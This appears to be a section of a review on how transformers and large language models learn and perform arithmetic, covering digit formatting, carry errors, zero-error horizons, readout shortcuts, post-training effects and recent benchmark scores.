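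The theorem holds for any position vectors, so position labels that help networks add longer numbers can't remove this difficulty by themselves. But real transformers can spread their attention over many positions, and earlier work had shown that transformers with unlimited numerical precision can in principle multiply. The theorem is also about what happens as numbers grow, so it doesn't rule out a small network that multiplies four-digit numbers.

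Sensitivity also helps to explain why training fails even when a solution exists. Earlier research found that a transformer can compute highly sensitive functions of long inputs only if its weights are set so precisely that small changes would spoil the result. Training is unlikely to find such weights. In Amiri and colleagues' experiments, small transformers trained on binary numbers of up to 16 digits failed to generalise without written steps, but succeeded at every length with the *N* log *N* method.

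### Rewriting the numbers

Changing the format can make a large difference even with standard training. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) trained a network the size of GPT-2 small on 300,000 products of numbers with one to five digits. They tried padding the numbers with zeros so that every problem has the same length, which turns 47 × 83 = 3901 into 00047 × 00083 = 0000003901. They also tried reversing the answer, here to 1093000000, so that the network writes the units first.

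| Format | Four-digit numbers | Five-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8% | 1% |
| Reversed answer | 28% | 2% |
| Padding | 73% | 59% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

Each row used the same network and the same number of examples, which is strong evidence that the ordinary format makes the method harder to learn. When the training data covered numbers of up to 15 digits, the network with both changes was almost perfect on numbers of up to 12 digits and got 84% of products of two 15-digit numbers right, without written steps. It did much worse on large numbers when the training data went up to 20 digits.

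Transformers can learn multi-digit multiplication from problems and answers alone, but a good format is not always enough. Bai and colleagues also used fixed-length numbers with the units first, yet their 12-layer network failed. Shen and colleagues, whose network succeeded, trained on many small products as well as large ones and went through 300,000 examples about 300 times. Counting repeats, that is about 90 million examples, compared with at most about 5 million for Bai and colleagues' standard network. Easier examples or longer training may have made the difference.

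Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, made an even smaller change by putting a space token between digits. They trained a six-layer transformer on products of four-digit numbers, with answers in the ordinary order and extra examples with many carries. The model got 1% of products right without the spaces, and 89%, 80% and 78% in three runs with them. It learned the digits at the ends of the answer first and the middle ones last.

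A plausible reason is that each space gives the network a position where it can prepare the next digit without also representing the previous one. To test whether the network used these positions for carries, the researchers replaced its activations at the space before the thousands digit with activations from another product, which had a different carry but nearly always the same column sum. Replacing the activations after the fifth layer changed the thousands digit to the one implied by the other carry in 84% of cases. The position therefore holds either the carry or the total of the column sum and the carry, and the network uses it. Most of the remaining errors were off by one, as a slightly wrong carry would produce.

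Satariyan and colleagues ran the format without spaces only once, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Spaces also give the network extra positions in which to compute. The experiment supports the claim that format matters, but it doesn't show whether the compact format makes the method harder to find or gives the network too few positions to carry it out.

### Does the difficulty belong to multiplication?

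Bai and colleagues attribute the failure of standard training to long-range dependencies, meaning that a digit of the answer depends on digits far away in the text. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the long distances come from writing the problem in a single line and having the network process it in a fixed number of steps, rather than from multiplication itself. In long multiplication on paper, each step involves only neighbouring digits.

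The argument is easiest to follow with the partial products in a grid.

| | 3 | 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **7** | 21 | 56 |
| **4** | 12 | 32 |

Products that belong in the same column of the answer, such as 12 and 56, lie on the same diagonal. Wei uses a binary version of this grid. At each step, every value moves one cell along its diagonal towards the first column, where the values add up. When a cell in that column holds 2 or more, it passes a carry to its neighbour. Repeating these two operations eventually leaves the answer in the first column.

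Wei trained a 321-parameter neural cellular automaton, a network that applies the same rule to every cell and its immediate neighbours. It trained on numbers of 2 to 6 bits and made no errors on random numbers of up to 4,096 bits, or about 1,230 decimal digits. All ten training runs with different random seeds succeeded.

This shows that multiplication does not require any single step to connect distant parts of the input. The first digit of a product still depends on the units digits, but the information now travels one cell at a time. The disagreement with Bai and colleagues is therefore partly about whether "long-range dependency" describes the task or the steps a particular network has to take.

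The set-up also helps the network a great deal. The grid already contains every partial product, so the network only has to move and add them. It also learned from the correct result of each step, like the grid agents that learned addition. Wei tested only binary numbers, and only 50 random pairs at each length above 16 bits. Such tests can miss rare failures, as they did with the Neural GPU.

A stronger test could establish whether the learned rule is exact for numbers of any length. The network takes only nine cells as input at a time, and no cell ever holds a value above 3 if the rule works correctly, so it would be feasible to check every combination that can occur.

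Layout alone does not explain the success. Wei gave the same grid to five other networks, including three transformers. All five learned to predict single steps perfectly, but failed on larger grids when they had to build on their own predictions over many steps. The experiment supports the view that format matters, as long as the network also repeats a local rule as many times as the problem needs.

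## How large language models calculate, with and without written steps

The networks in the previous section trained only on multiplication, while chatbots learn arithmetic along with many other skills. A chatbot may write the answer immediately, write out the calculation first, or run a program that does the arithmetic. Many models also produce hidden reasoning before they answer, even when the user asks only for the answer. Scores are therefore hard to compare unless the tests allowed the same methods.

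### Long sums without visible steps

In February 2026, Bie and colleagues published a test of long addition on models from 2024 and 2025. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they gave every model 100 pairs of random numbers to add and told it to write just the answer. Every model that could not run code became less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most models already made some mistakes at 20 digits. Bie and colleagues did not report the models' reasoning settings, so GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can reason before they answer, may have used hidden steps for some of their answers.

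Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short Python script to add the numbers. Its remaining errors came from not running code or from miscopying the result.

Two descriptions fit most of the errors that the models made without code:

- *Misalignment.* The model adds the numbers with one of them shifted sideways. Shifting 347 one place to the left turns 347 + 256 into 3,470 + 256 = 3,726. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if at least its first six digits matched a shifted sum, which would almost never happen by chance.
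- *Borderline carry.* A column's total, including any incoming carry, is exactly 9 or 10, and the model carries at 9 or fails to carry at 10. In 347 + 256, the tens column totals 10, so missing its carry gives 503.

| Model | Digits per token | Errors that fit either description | Usual shift in misaligned sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to 3 | 87.9% | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | up to 3 | 77.5% | 3 places |
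| GPT-5 | up to 3 | 62.9% | either direction |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4% | 1 place |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4% | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% | 1 place |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors involved borderline carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. Some models also wrote answers that were far too long, a few of them with thousands of digits.

### Shifts of one token

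When the models misalign two numbers, they usually shift one of them by the length of a token. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o group digits in threes and tend to shift a number by three places, while the Gemini and Gemma models use one token per digit and tend to shift by one place. The models seem to pair each token of one number with a token next to the correct one in the other number.

GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Its tokens hold up to three digits, so a 30-digit number fills ten tokens exactly, while a 31-digit number leaves a single digit in an eleventh. This short last token seems to have caused errors even though both numbers in each sum had the same length and so were grouped the same way. Bie and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse made GPT-4 more accurate by using separators to group digits from the right,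 as in 1,347,256.

Grouping digits into tokens cannot be the whole explanation for misalignment, because the models with one digit per token misaligned numbers more often overall. Longer tokens may even reduce these errors, since they leave fewer tokens to line up.

In misaligned answers, the first six or more digits are correct for the shifted numbers, so the model was adding columns and carrying properly, but pairing the wrong digits. These errors look more like a failure to track digit positions than an inability to add.

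### Borderline carries as independent errors

About one in five columns of a random sum adds up to 9 or 10. Bie and colleagues suggest that a model has the same probability *p* of error at each of these columns, independently of the others. If a sum has *n* such columns and the model makes no other mistakes, the probability of a correct answer is (1 − *p*)^*n*, the same formula that Dziri and colleagues applied to the steps of a multiplication.

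| Length of the numbers | Borderline columns (*n*) | Right answers if *p* = 0.01 | Right answers if *p* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 digits | about 4 | 96% | 81% |
| 50 digits | about 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 100 digits | about 20 | 82% | 36% |

To test this, the researchers selected sums with exactly 15 borderline columns and counted how many of those columns each model got right before its first mistake. If errors are independent and *p* is the chance of a mistake at each borderline column, the chance of getting exactly *i* right first is *p*(1 − *p*)^*i*. The researchers chose *p* for each model to match its overall success rate. Gemma 3 27B followed this pattern closely. Several other models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last borderline column, near the right-hand end of the answer.

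The noisy carry signal that Wen and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B would cause errors in the same places.

The faulty rule that looks only one column to the right also answers 503 to 347 + 256, but it fits the evidence less well. That rule never carries from a column that totals 9, whereas the models sometimes did so when they shouldn't have. This error and the opposite one, failing to carry from such a column when a carry was due, were both much more common than any other combination of wrong digit and column total.

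The steady error rate is consistent with models following a learned procedure and occasionally making a mistake, but Bie and colleagues gave each model each sum only once, so they could not check whether the errors changed between attempts. A flaw that depends on many digits at once could cause errors that look random across different sums but produce the same wrong answer each time a sum is repeated.

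### The smallest product a model gets wrong

A model with high average accuracy can still make mistakes on small problems. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, proposes measuring a model's zero-error horizon, the largest size up to which it gets every problem right. For multiplication, the size is the larger of the two numbers. GPT-5.2 had to give only the answer, without tools and apparently without hidden reasoning. It got all 15,876 products of numbers from 1 to 126 right, but gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414, so its horizon is 126.

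The wrong answer 10,314 for 127 × 82 is what a forgotten carry would give. In long multiplication, 127 × 82 is 254 + 10,160. The tens digits, 5 and 6, add up to 11, and dropping the carry turns 10,414 into 10,314. But a model could also get 10,314 without using columns, by combining the correct last two digits with a slightly wrong estimate of the size. We therefore can't tell from this answer alone whether the model made a mistake in long multiplication or used heuristics that failed.

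Sato looked for a pattern in seven sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, again having them answer immediately. The table shows five of the sizes.

| Parameters | Zero-error horizon | Accuracy on products up to 99 × 99 | Errors that miss by 10, 20, … or 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0 | 55.0% | 58% |
| 1.5 billion | 20 | 75.9% | 78% |
| 7 billion | 22 | 93.2% | 84% |
| 32 billion | 33 | 98.6% | 86% |
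| 72 billion | 42 | 98.6% | 90% |

The smallest model gave 2 as the answer to 1 × 1. The two largest models were equally accurate, but the 72-billion-parameter model had a longer horizon because it made its first mistake later. However, a single error can change the horizon, and so can the wording of the question. The 14-billion-parameter model's horizon ranged from 26 to 43 across five prompts.

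Sato argues that larger Qwen models rely less on memory and more on an algorithm, partly because their wrong answers are more often off by a multiple of ten, as a carrying mistake would cause. But such an error shows only that the last digit is right, and many partial rules would also get that digit right.

Sato also compared correctness with how often each product appears in a large collection of web text. The correlation fell from 0.27 for the smallest model to 0.04 for the largest. Some of that fall was unavoidable, because when a model gets only 1.4% of answers wrong, the correlation cannot be much above 0.2, even if every error is on one of the rarest products. The results are consistent with larger models relying less on memorisation, but they don't show what those models do instead.

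### Wrong digits that stay odd or even

In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) examined the wrong digits in models' answers. They asked five small models to calculate 16,991 products, ranging from single-digit to three-digit by four-digit multiplication, with no tools and no room for written steps.

Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% of the products right. When it got the tens digit wrong, it still correctly made the digit odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% for random errors. For 47 × 83 = 3,901, a wrong answer such as 3,921 or 3,941 is therefore much more likely than 3,911.

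Slips in long multiplication would not normally do this. A carry that is off by one changes whether a digit is odd or even, and forgetting carries would leave that unchanged only some of the time. A better explanation is that the models compute the answer's remainder after division by 20, which determines its last digit and whether its tens digit is odd or even. Feucht and colleagues found a wave with a period of 20 in Llama 3.1 8B, so a similar signal in Qwen is plausible, but Bolton and colleagues did not examine the models' internals.

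Other models showed this pattern more weakly or barely at all. Qwen3.5-0.8B was more accurate than its larger relative, at 60.8%, but when it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even only 69.5% of the time. Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B were close to chance on this measure, though both got fewer than 30% of the products right.

Errors near the front of long answers showed another pattern: 64% of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column were off by one. A noisy carry or a noisy estimate of size could cause such errors. But the noise model that Wen and colleagues developed for addition fitted the two-digit products worse than a constant error rate did. One explanation therefore doesn't account for all the mistakes of even a single model.

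### The amount of writing

When models can write out their work, the amount they write can greatly affect their scores. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) rate the difficulty of a multiplication problem by multiplying the total number of digits in the two factors by the number of nonzero digits. The rating for 47 × 36 is 4 × 4 = 16. For two four-digit numbers without zeros it is 64, and for two five-digit numbers without zeros it is 100.

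On typed problems, accuracy falls to an estimated 50% at a rating of 53 for GPT-4o, 69 for GPT-5.4 and 70 for Grok 4.20. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to 100 and began to fail only at around 360, equivalent to multiplying two ten-digit numbers. But it produced at least ten times as many tokens as the other models and took over an hour on sets of problems that they finished in minutes. The comparison does not control for the amount of reasoning, so much of Gemini's advantage may come from writing more.

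Written steps can still contain mistakes, but they make the mistakes easier to find. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B multiplied 62 by 79 step by step, without tools. It wrote both partial products correctly, 558 and 4,340, but gave their sum as 4,858 instead of 4,898. The sum requires no carrying. In the tens column, the model should have added 5 and 4 but wrote 5, as if it had copied the upper digit without adding the lower one. After further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, the model solved this problem correctly.

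Training a model to use one method may not improve its arithmetic. Balter and colleagues trained separate versions of Qwen3-VL-30B on worked examples of long multiplication, splitting a number into parts, and rounding and adjusting, as in 49 × 51 = 50² − 1. In 432 comparisons with the original model, the new versions turned 113 right answers into wrong ones and corrected only one. A version that learned only the style of the worked examples also got worse, so the decline may have come more from the training text than from the methods.

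### Copying the last number

After writing out a calculation, a model must turn it into a final answer. In *The Readout Shortcut* (May 2026), Liu showed that small models may do this by copying the last number they wrote. Liu tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, without tools, on GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems. Liu took written solutions that had led to right answers, changed some of the numbers, and had the model give a final answer from the altered text.

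| Text before the final answer | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original solution | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |
| Wrong intermediate numbers, right final number | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| Right intermediate numbers, wrong final number | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Right intermediate numbers, final number removed | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| No written solution | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

Wrong intermediate numbers had little effect on the answer as long as the final number was right, but a wrong final number made the answer wrong even when all the earlier steps were correct. When Liu removed that number, Qwen's accuracy rose from 7.6% to 39.9%. Qwen could therefore complete some of these calculations itself, but did not when there was a number to copy. Gemma scored low on the original solutions because it had difficulty with the experiment's format.

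The wording that introduced a number mattered as well as its position. When Liu added a wrong number after the right answer, in a phrase such as "the answer is", Qwen and Llama gave the wrong number about nine times out of ten. When the word "Note" introduced it instead, Qwen gave the wrong number 21% of the time and Llama 34%. Gemma usually did not give the wrong number when it could handle the format.

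Two larger models behaved differently. Qwen2.5-7B copied the added number 9.5% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so less than a third of the time. Both still relied heavily on the right answer appearing somewhere in the text. Correct intermediate numbers also raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by about 20 percentage points, but barely raised that of the 1-billion-parameter version. Two models are too few to establish a trend with size.

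Copying the last number is usually sensible, and people do the same when they read the answer off the bottom line of a calculation. It is a shortcut because it fails when the last number is wrong, even if the correct steps are there to check it against. The written steps may still have been useful, since the model had to work out the last number somehow before it could copy it. Liu makes no claim about how the models produce their steps.

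In ordinary use, the three models' final answers matched the last number in their written steps 96–97% of the time. When the final answer was wrong, it still matched 91–96% of the time, so most wrong answers had already appeared in the steps.

### How later training changes written addition

After pretraining, developers give a language model further training, called post-training, to make it more useful. In November 2026, Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied how this affects written addition. Dalton compared three versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage:

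- *the example-trained version*, which learned from sample answers
- *the preference-trained version*, which then learned from comparisons between better and worse answers
- *the final version*, which also had reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check

The models added numbers of two, four or six digits without tools. Writing out steps raised the final version's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points over answering at once, but gave the earlier versions no statistically significant gain. The comparison covers only problems that a model finished both with and without steps, which excludes many six-digit sums because the final version often failed to stop writing on them. The difference between the final version's gain and the example-trained version's could be due to chance.

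Dalton got clearer results by giving each version the steps that another had written and asking it for the final answer. All three versions did about equally well when given the same steps, and all did best with steps from the final version. The later training therefore seems to have improved how well the model writes steps more than how well it uses them.

Simple classifiers could read carries from the activations of Olmo's example-trained and final versions about equally well. But Dalton could not reliably change an answer by changing this signal. A method meant to exchange only the part of the activations that held the carry produced the whole predicted answer for 1 of 64 pairs of sums in the example-trained version and 8 of 64 in the final one. Replacing the activations entirely just before the model worked out a column never produced the predicted answer. Quirke and colleagues had managed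 such exchanges in small networks trained only on arithmetic. Olmo may store carries in a form that these methods miss, or the signal may have little effect on its answers.

The written carries had a more visible effect. Suppose the model writes that the tens add up to 12, so it must carry 1, and then adds this 1 to the hundreds. Dalton hid these statements from the final version by stopping it from attending to them. Hiding only the second changed the hundreds digit no more often than hiding a random statement, but hiding both changed it significantly more often than hiding a random pair. The model could apparently recover the carry from one statement if it lost the other. Hiding both also changed other digits, so the effect was not limited to the carry.

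These results support the view that this model relies partly on written carries, even though it also holds carry information internally. They do not show that it follows the school method from start to finish.

### Word problems with altered numbers

Written steps also help with word problems, where a model has to choose the calculation before doing it. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues created GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. Even when models could write out their steps, though not use tools, their scores varied from one set of numbers to another, and most did worse than on the original problems.

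Mirzadeh and colleagues added clauses to word problems that sound relevant but do not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such clauses lowered scores by up to 65%, and the researchers concluded that the models were imitating familiar solutions instead of reasoning.

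The results from changing the numbers don't support so strong a conclusion. If a model is right 90% of the time, its score would vary by about three percentage points between sets of 100 questions by chance alone. Liu describes the new numbers as coming from outside the range of the original problems, so they may also be harder to calculate with. Barman and colleagues found that larger quantities can make a model's answer wrong even when it has the right formula.

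The irrelevant clauses are better evidence of a shortcut, because the rule "use every number in the question" works on most school problems but fails when a number is irrelevant. Still, a reader who expects every detail to matter might also wonder whether to include the small kiwis in the total. Other distractors, such as those in *First Heuristic Then Rational*, hurt GPT-4's performance much less, even in 2024.

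Newer models do well on unfamiliar word problems even without written steps. GSM1k is a set of problems written to resemble GSM8K, to check for memorised answers. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a September 2026 test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to answer immediately, without hidden reasoning. It got 97% of 1,205 GSM1k problems right, compared with 84% for the earlier GPT-5.5 under similar conditions. Memorised GSM8K answers cannot explain this score. The result does not establish how GPT-6 Astra would handle irrelevant clauses, since GSM1k was not designed to include them.

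### Scores of the newest models

The same test included 500 arithmetic problems from *Think Fast* (2026), each combining two to five whole numbers by addition, subtraction or multiplication. Both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 scored 100% without reasoning. These are mental arithmetic problems, much shorter than the sums Bie and colleagues used, and a test of this size could miss an error rate of 0.5%. But the results show that the best models no longer need written steps for ordinary calculations.

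*LLM Mental Math* (2025, updated June 2026) is an informal check of multiplication. It tests models on seven products, five times each, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. It does not state whether the models could use reasoning or tools.

| Model | Right answers out of 35 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 | 35 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 Mini | 30 |
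| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 10 |

According to the page, no model solved the largest product in May 2025, but the answer key was wrong at the time. The author had calculated it in JavaScript, which rounds whole numbers of that size, so the check would have marked a correct answer wrong. The results also reveal little about multiplication in general, because the test has only seven problems, most with digits that run in order, and models may well have seen 987,654,321 × 123,456,789 in puzzles.

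Mohsenvand's test is harder, and GPT-6.1 Sol made only three errors on it. Most of these recent results are for OpenAI's models, so they do not show how rival models released this autumn compare.

Reliability has improved less than the best scores might suggest. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, December 2026) reported on Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of how often models answer easy questions correctly on every attempt. The best model scored 92.4%. That score is not for arithmetic, but repeating arithmetic questions in the same way would help to tell slips from a faulty rule.

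Deliberately hard sums would help to find rare errors. Suppose a model makes a mistake in one of every thousand borderline columns, meaning those whose digits total 9 or 10. It would get 98% of random 100-digit sums right and about 82% of random 1,000-digit sums, but only 37% of 1,000-digit sums constructed so that every column is borderline. A model with a reliable method for carrying should do about as well on these sums as on random ones of the same length.
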